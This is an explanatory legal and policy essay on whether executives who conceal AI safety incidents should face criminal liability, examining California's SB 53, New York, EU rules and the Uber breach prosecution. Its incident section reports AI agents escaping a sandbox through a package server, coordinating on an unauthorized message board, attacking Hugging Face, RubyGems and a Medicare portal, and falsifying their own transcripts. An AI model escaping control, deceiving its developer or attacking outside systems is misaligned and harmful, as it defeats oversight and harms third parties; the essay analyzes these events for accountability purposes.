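# Personal criminal liability for executives who conceal AI safety incidents

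## Hidden AI incidents and the people who could be charged

Companies that develop advanced AI are usually the first to learn of an AI safety incident, such as the theft of a model, a test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon, or a model breaking into computers. When a company hides an incident, any legal consequences mostly fall on the company, as a fine or a lawsuit, and seldom on the person who decided to hide it.

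Legislators could change that by making concealment a crime for which individual executives can go to prison. Whether they should depends on whether someone who hides an AI incident deserves criminal punishment, and on whether the threat of punishment would expose more incidents. The threat might not do so even if the punishment is deserved, because people who fear prosecution may also stop looking for problems or writing them down.

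Concealment here means a deliberate act or omission that keeps an incident from someone entitled to know about it.

### Three kinds of incident

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Suppose a security engineer finds that an outsider has copied the weights of an unreleased model, and the chief security officer changes the passwords but tells nobody outside the company. The thief still has the model, and governments that might have prepared for its misuse don't know it was stolen.

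A dangerous capability finding is a test result. Suppose a model under evaluation gives a layperson usable help toward a biological weapon, and an executive has the result cut from the company's safety report. The executive has hidden a warning, though nobody has been harmed yet.

Harmful or uncontrolled behavior by a model needs no invented example. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools, with little supervision.)

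These incidents differ in how easily an outsider can discover them. An agent that attacks someone else's computers leaves traces there. A theft of weights may leave traces only in the developer's own logs, and a capability finding may exist only in the developer's test results. The public record is therefore weighted toward misbehavior by agents, and would be even if thefts and capability findings were common. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 AI agent incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) similarly warn that their data could include only cases that somebody observed and then disclosed. They draw no conclusion about how often such incidents happen.

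### The incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not know whose system it was. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure.

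OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out through a package server called Artifactory and went looking for answers on Hugging Face. No human directed the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, as Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

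Who at OpenAI knew what, and when, is the part that matters for personal liability. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
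- On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.
- Between July 11 and 13 the agents compromised Hugging Face.
- On July 17, having read Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.
- On July 19 a new alert set off an investigation. On July 20 OpenAI connected the two events and informed Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public.

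The July 17 inquiry is good evidence that the people who made it did not yet suspect their own agents. But other employees had known parts of the story for weeks. OpenAI said in the blog post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders handling the July 5 incident were not aware of the message board or of what it meant that agents were communicating. This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, though it hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

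An earlier incident came out later, through researchers' analysis of public software packages. In May, someone flooded RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language, with more than 2,000 packages in two days. RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. On September 11, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published their reconstruction in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents behind them had tried to exploit an unknown flaw to steal users' access keys. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had succeeded.

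OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after that report, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages. The researchers understood from conversations in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible, according to *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026).

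On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files as well as public ones, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on September 10. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives both dates and adds that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

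Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's delay "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the Medicare breach may have touched three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Emails and texts show that there were also delays in Canberra (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

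After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions into outside systems that Slabe describes as "previously unnoticed". It disclosed them on July 30. A later review found a fourth that the first scan of the transcripts had missed. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the most serious of the four: a Claude model published a malicious software package, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

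### Late, unnoticed or concealed

These incidents don't prove concealment, although the RubyGems and Medicare disclosures were late by any ordinary standard. Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed until the company searched for them. OpenAI staff had noticed the warning signs of the Hugging Face attack, but the company says nobody recognized the attack itself until July 20. Disclosure followed a day later.

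The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the RubyGems report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either the company still could not work out from its own logs that it had attacked RubyGems, or it knew and decided not to say so. Both are bad, as Willison says, but only the second is concealment, and a prosecutor would have to prove it. A third possibility, which Willison does not list, is that some employees had found the episode and were still checking it when the researchers published. OpenAI's statement at the time did refer to a continuing "broader review of agent activity".

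The Medicare dates have the same limit. They show when the agent got in and when the agency heard. For a charge of concealment, the relevant period starts on the day somebody at OpenAI understood what had happened, and the 84 days do not by themselves show when that was. The company normally holds the evidence that would (who read which alert, who advised waiting, and what reason they gave).

In a large organization, knowledge of an incident can be split among different people, as the Hugging Face timeline shows. One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again on June 27, but the leaders on July 5 did not know of it. The company as a whole had most of the facts, but possibly no single person did, and only individuals can be imprisoned.

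### Who can be guilty, and of what state of mind

A wrong can have civil consequences, criminal ones or both. In a civil case, an injured party or a regulator sues, and the loser pays money or obeys a court's order. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for imprisonment. Slabe, a research fellow and former lawyer, wants a new criminal offense for AI companies. Slabe argues that damages "only move money between two parties", while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and lets a court supervise the company's reform.

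Civil suits also need a willing plaintiff. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but partnered with it to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on its neighbors. If a developer hides an incident, the victim may not know whom to sue; RubyGems did not know for four months.

Criminal liability can fall on a company, an individual, or both. In the United States, a corporation is guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law, Slabe explains, requires that a senior manager acted within the scope of their authority. Both rules require a person with a guilty mind, so neither fits what the agents did to Hugging Face, because an AI system is not an employee and no employee ordered the attack. Concealment avoids this problem because a person must decide not to tell anyone what the agents did, and a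 court can examine that person's state of mind.

Lawyers sort states of mind into grades, which the example of the stolen weights can illustrate. The chief security officer is negligent if they missed a theft that a reasonably careful officer would have noticed. The officer is reckless if they saw signs of a theft, realized there was a serious risk, and carried on regardless. Acting knowingly means being aware that the weights are gone and that the authorities have not been told. Willfulness usually also requires that the officer knew the law required a report and withheld it anyway, though American courts interpret the word differently from one statute to another.

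The grade of fault that an offense requires can decide a case. A leader in the position that OpenAI describes for July 5 would have handled a security incident without knowing about the message board. If the offense requires knowledge, that leader is not guilty, provided the ignorance is real. If negligence is enough, the prosecution can ask whether a careful leader would have found out, given that colleagues had seen the board in May. Negligence makes sense as a standard for letting an incident happen or failing to report it on time. It fits concealment poorly, because people can't deliberately hide something they haven't noticed.

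American law makes an exception that allows senior officers to be convicted of some offenses without proof of fault. The Supreme Court upheld such convictions over violations committed by subordinates in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). The officers did not need to have taken part in the violations or known about them, but an officer could avoid liability by showing that he or she had been powerless to prevent them. Slabe notes that the Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offenses with modest penalties. Long prison terms normally require proof of fault, though the fault can be slight. In Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which an officer faces up to 25 years in prison where negligence causes a death.

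Criminal law also distinguishes acts from omissions. Deleting logs or ordering a subordinate to rewrite an incident summary is an act, while saying nothing is an omission, which is generally a crime only if the law imposed a duty to act. The liability of an executive who just keeps quiet therefore depends on whether they had a duty to disclose, meaning an obligation to tell a named recipient about a defined event within a set time. According to a legal analysis that Slabe cites, the new state AI statutes may not have required disclosure even of the Hugging Face attack.

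### Harm, silence and lies

Proposals to punish people over AI incidents often conflate causing harm, failing to report it, and lying about it. In the hypothetical theft, a law could punish the loss of the weights through poor security, the failure to report the theft, or a letter falsely assuring a regulator that the company's models are secure.

Under Slabe's proposal, a company would commit an offense if an AI system it developed and deployed, even internally, caused damage above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is modeled on a British offense of failing to prevent fraud, under which the organization must prove that it had reasonable procedures. Slabe accepts that better reporting rules would give the public more information, but holds that they "cannot mark conduct as wrongful". This seems to overlook that a legislature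 can attach a criminal penalty to a failure to report, which would make the failure itself the wrong. Slabe nearly concedes this by accepting that a missed reporting deadline might lead to liability regardless of anyone's state of mind.

Harm offenses also discourage disclosure, which the other two do not. If letting the agents out is a crime, an executive who reports the escape gives the prosecutor the first piece of evidence, whereas an offense of failing to report gives the executive a reason to come forward. A legal system can have both offenses, but an executive deciding whether to report will weigh the risk of being charged with one against the risk of being charged with the other.

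Before a legislature can punish silence, it must define what people have to report, to whom and how soon. The law must also handle cases like the ones above, in which the facts emerged gradually and their significance became clear only at the end. A company may also disclose only part of what happened. When OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems episode, it said that its agents had used the platform for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. Kitts and colleagues had reported attempts to steal access keys. Both accounts can be true, because the agents may have used harmful methods to carry out harmless tasks. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement would have missed what alarmed the researchers, but that is far from proof that anyone made a false statement.

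Lies are the most familiar of the three to prosecutors. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about a material matter within its jurisdiction, whether or not it involves AI. Prosecutors need not show that the accused had a duty to volunteer information, because the accused chose to speak. But they must show that the accused knew the statement was false, and early accounts of AI incidents are often honest mistakes. In its July report, Anthropic attributed its intrusions more to a faulty test setup than to misaligned models, partly because the models had stated in their written reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased toward that convenient belief. It had changed its explanation publicly, which suggests an honest mistake rather than a lie.

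An executive who stays silent about an AI safety incident has not lied, and may have committed no crime if no agency is asking questions, no statute requires a report, and the executive destroys nothing. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief over a hidden data breach, but he hid it while a federal agency was already questioning the company.

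## What AI developers must report, and who is penalized

California was the first American state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents to the government. Its law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, and the European Union's AI Act contains a separate reporting duty. It is doubtful that any of these laws covers the July attack on Hugging Face, although most people would expect a law on AI incidents to do so.

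### California's four categories

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a frontier model). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large or not, it must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

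- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

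A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

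The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will produce an anonymized summary once a year. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim, so even if the RubyGems attack had qualified, OpenAI could have obeyed the law without telling RubyGems.

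Three of the four categories apply only after harm has occurred. Commentators often call this a requirement of physical harm, though a property loss above $1 billion would also satisfy the catastrophic category. In the stolen weights example, the chief security officer who changes the passwords and tells nobody has not put the company in breach of SB 53's reporting duty unless the theft has led to a death or an injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. The company could owe California no incident report even if an executive knew that a hostile government held a model capable of helping to build a weapon.

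This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's findings, which describe timely reports as essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". The likely explanation is political. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom signed SB 53 only after Wiener's side had softened it in response to industry pressure. SB 53 uses broader wording in its whistleblower protections, where the definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect what their employer must report.

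A dangerous capability finding is not a critical safety incident, but the state can learn of one in other ways. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

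SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. So the company whose executive cuts a bioweapon result from its safety report could well be in violation, but the company that says nothing about its stolen weights probably is not.

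### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

In July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the California definition to the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by the legal site Lawfare. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the three harm categories do not apply. The remaining category is deception, and Arnold and Llerena found uncertainty at each step of that analysis.

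Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI? They got past its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But perhaps they were just using every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception has become stronger since then. Some agents successfully falsified their own transcripts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. (LawAI is the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, which also carries Arnold and Llerena's article.)

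Under SB 53, this element is met only if the behavior occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguably met, and that seems right. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill on set tasks inside a sandbox. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it did not design the test to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

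The hardest element is whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted it, because an intrusion with modest losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and almost any gain in capability raises the risk somewhat. The opposing case is stronger than they allow, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight after evading their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. Still, a company lawyer could advise in good faith that the attack was not reportable, and an executive who relied on that advice would be a very poor target for prosecution.

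If the attack did qualify, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, two weeks after it told the public. The 15 days would have started on July 20, when OpenAI says it connected its agents to the intrusion. The required report would also have contained less than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including how well OpenAI had secured the sandbox, how long the breach went undetected, and whether similar earlier incidents should have warned the company. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of these questions, including the last, which an investigator of concealment would ask first.

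The time limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 also does not specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. In a company where one team saw the message board in May and the leaders still did not know of it in July, the deadline could move by weeks depending on whose knowledge counts.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act might have filled the gap. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a theft of model weights, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. Arnold and Llerena write that New York, California and Illinois (whose law is SB 315) now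 define a critical safety incident identically. The same obstacles therefore apply to the Hugging Face attack in all three states.

New York's RAISE Act, which does not take effect until January 1, 2027, sets a tighter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline is of little use for an incident that falls outside the definition.

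### The European duty

The EU AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information about them "without undue delay". The recipient is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

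- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI explains that this list fits AI models badly because EU legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for the underlying models but kept the old definition of a serious incident.

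Harm to property is the only EU category that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no known fact points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But in rules about AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. On that reading, copying every record in a company's database would not count, though burning out its servers might. California's SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but the loss has to exceed $1 billion.

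The European Commission has tried to fix the definition through guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights as examples. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, similarly commits signatories to report if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. After learning that their model was involved, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Under these deadlines, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report.

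It is unclear whether the guidelines cover a model that attacks someone other than its developer. LawAI argues that they do, because the Commission's examples include "self-exfiltration", in which the model is the attacker and copies out its own weights. But such a model is still breaching its own developer's security, so the example only partly supports the argument. The Hugging Face case may be covered regardless, because the agents had broken through OpenAI's own defenses and taken over one of its servers before they reached Hugging Face. That looks like a breach related to the model's infrastructure even on a narrow reading.

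Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems attack, according to LawAI, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI suspects that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack at least partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. If so, the company may have believed it did not have to report, and the present wording would make it difficult to show that this belief was unreasonable, let alone dishonest.

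### Models that nobody has released

OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one "not intended for public release". That status could put the model outside either regime, for different reasons.

SB 53 covers unreleased models, and its reporting form has a place to indicate that an incident involved internal use. But the incident has to involve a frontier model, and LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a model below the threshold may soon be more capable than today's best models. Even a serious incident would not be reportable if it were caused entirely by such a model.

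The EU's AI Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to models still in development or used only internally. The EU probably had a claim to a report in July because the incident involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside OpenAI's internal one. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after its agents had broken out of the sandbox but before they compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part, because a report that left out the main attacker would be useless. If OpenAI had run the test with the internal model alone, it would have had a respectable argument that it didn't need to report anything.

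The exception could easily become the normal case. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Outsiders are also least likely to discover incidents that involve only those models.

### Attempts to widen the duty

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom's September 18 response to the summer's incidents, gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the AI safety laws. One item was a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported.

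LawAI submitted its own proposal, which would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, even if nobody is harmed. A developer would have to report that someone had accessed, altered or copied an unreleased model's weights without permission, that a model had got around the developer's controls, that a model had carried out a cyberattack on its own, or that an incident had damaged or disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to report deaths, serious injuries and major property damage that a model materially helped cause, if the harm arose from one of the listed catastrophic dangers or from automated AI research. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold and those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation.

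The Hugging Face attack would be reportable on two grounds under this definition, and so would the silent theft of weights. LawAI chose observable events because a developer can't confidently judge whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. That choice would also make a criminal case much easier to prove. An email or an alert can prove that an executive knew someone had copied the weights. It is much harder to prove the executive knew that the theft had "materially increased" a risk of mass casualties, and an expert witness for the defense could always disagree that it had.

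One part of the proposal would require developers to report near misses, and anything else that in their own opinion bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI sees no legal uncertainty in this, because the test is what the developer itself believes. That test works for a company trying to comply, but it would be an awkward basis for charging an individual, because the prosecution would have to prove that the accused held an opinion they could deny holding.

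LawAI also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, and wants developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. These powers may matter more to executives than the new definition, because once an agency can demand answers under oath, a person who lies to it or destroys the records risks prosecution under ordinary criminal law.

The state published its recommendations on November 18. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing, and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of the headline proposals concerns penalties for individuals. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another executive order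 within a week to prepare agencies for the new laws. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants "full incident reporting" in law and would probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session. The 2025 definition remains in force for now.

The federal government has moved more slowly, and mostly toward voluntary arrangements. On July 21, the day OpenAI came forward, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The White House reviews models around the time of their release and, as part of this process, encourages companies to share their proprietary models. Much of the process is secret, as Coleman (2026) complains in *Coleman’s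 AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

When reporting is voluntary, an executive who wants to hide a serious incident is safest saying nothing, because staying silent is legal and knowingly filing a false report with a federal agency may be a crime.

A federal standard could also displace the state laws. President Trump has instructed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. In June 2026 that effort was stalled, awaiting an overdue Commerce Department evaluation, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets developers comply through a federal standard if the Office of Emergency Services has found that standard at least substantially equivalent.

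### Who pays

These laws impose civil or administrative penalties on the company, not on the executive who decides to hide an incident.

| Law | Recipient of the report | Time limit | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer |
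| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider of the model |

California's $1 million penalty is small. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a victim such as RubyGems cannot. The European fine is large enough to hurt a developer, but the Commission gained the power to impose it only in August 2026, after the Hugging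 Face attack.

SB 53 also does not distinguish between concealment and delay. A large developer is liable if it "fails to report an incident", whatever the reason. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could presumably punish a cover-up more harshly than a missed deadline, but the maximum is $1 million for both.

California once came closer to personal liability. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime for which the person who signs can go to prison. Wiener announced in August 2024 that amendments had replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. SB 53 has no comparable provision and does not require any named officer to sign an incident report or vouch for its accuracy. The federal crime of lying to a federal agency would not normally apply to a false report to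 a state office.

SB 53's internal reporting rule could still matter to individual executives. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. An officer who has received a report will struggle to claim ignorance of what it described. SB 53 does not punish officers for ignoring a report, so a prosecutor who wanted to use one as evidence of knowledge would have to charge a crime under another law, such as obstruction, which means corruptly trying to impede an official investigation.

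## Concealment as a crime: the Uber breach case

In October 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstruction and misprision of felony. Misprision is the federal crime of knowing about another person's felony, concealing it and not reporting it. Sullivan had hidden a theft of data about 57 million people while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, was investigating how Uber protected data. According to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), this was likely the first time a security executive had faced criminal charges for mishandling a data breach.

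The case did not involve AI, but a security chief who hid a theft of model weights would be in much the same position as Sullivan, except that there might be no federal agency asking questions.

### Two breaches

In May 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's data storage in code an engineer had left public on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The hacker used it to download the names and license numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber disclosed the breach in early 2015, and the FTC opened an investigation. That April, Uber hired Sullivan, who had prosecuted computer crime for the Justice Department and run security at Facebook. In May the FTC formally demanded information from Uber, including about any other unauthorized access to users' personal data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Sullivan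 gave FTC staff a presentation in March 2016 and testified under oath on November 4.

Ten days later he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have found a major vulnerability. His team confirmed that hackers had got into Uber's private GitHub account in October, found the same kind of key, and copied unencrypted data, including the records of millions of users and about 600,000 driver's license numbers.

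The hackers wanted a six-figure sum. Sullivan's team paid them through Uber's "bug bounty" program, which rewarded outsiders for reporting security flaws. The program normally paid at most $10,000, but Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. They signed a non-disclosure agreement in which they promised to delete the data and keep quiet. The agreement presented the hack as research and falsely stated that the hackers had not taken any data. Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer, testified that this wording was Sullivan's idea, and that Sullivan kept it after Clark pointed out that it was wrong. The hackers signed under pseudonyms. In January 2017 Uber identified them as two men aged 19 and 20 and had them sign again under their real names.

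Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and that people outside the security group were to be told that "this investigation does not exist". The team recorded in its incident log that he had just testified on this topic. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion in his case, describes how he dealt with the FTC. Uber had told the agency that its stored data was encrypted. The breach showed that some of it was not, but Sullivan did not correct those statements and approved new ones to the same effect. He also did not tell Uber's general counsel about the breach, though he told other employees that he had.

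When Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, asked about the incident, Sullivan replied that the hackers had not downloaded any data. He also misstated when Uber had paid them and left out how much it paid and how large the breach was. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and Clark, and disclosed the breach in November 2017, a year after the email. The FTC withdrew from its settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with extra reporting obligations.

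The two hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. Their pleas show that they had also broken into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to ransom its data. The U.S. Attorney's Office says the Lynda.com intrusion came after Sullivan had helped cover up the Uber breach. If so, promptly reporting the Uber breach to the FBI might have prevented the attack on Lynda.com.

### Sentence and appeals

A grand jury indicted Sullivan in September 2020. Prosecutors later added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before the four-week trial. Obstruction carried up to five years in prison and misprision up to three. Prosecutors asked for 15 months.

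On May 4, 2023, Judge William Orrick sentenced Uber's former chief security officer to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine instead of prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The sentence also included 200 hours of community service. Orrick acknowledged that the prosecution was close to unprecedented, but warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

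The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld both convictions in March 2025. That November it refused to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026). Sullivan's probation should have ended by then.

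The convictions therefore stand, and the Ninth Circuit's reading of the two offenses binds the federal trial courts in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, so the office that prosecuted Sullivan would be a natural one to bring a case against an executive at either company.

### "Doing his job"

Sullivan's lawyers, however, argue in *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan* (Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds, 2023) that the government prosecuted him for protecting Uber's drivers. They say the hackers deleted the data, none of it leaked, and no user was harmed. According to them, Sullivan did not lie to the FTC, destroy evidence or tell anyone else to conceal anything. They also say he was not in charge of Uber's response to the FTC, because outside lawyers handled 95 percent of the communications and in-house lawyers handled most of the rest.

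The brief also stresses that about 30 other people at Uber knew about the incident, and none of them proposed telling the FTC. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, received regular updates and approved the payment. Clark, the in-house lawyer, had worked out a theory that state law did not require Uber to report the breach. He testified at trial that Sullivan had directed him to find one, but he did so in exchange for immunity.

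Prosecutors charged only Sullivan and the two hackers over the breach, and did not charge Kalanick or Clark.

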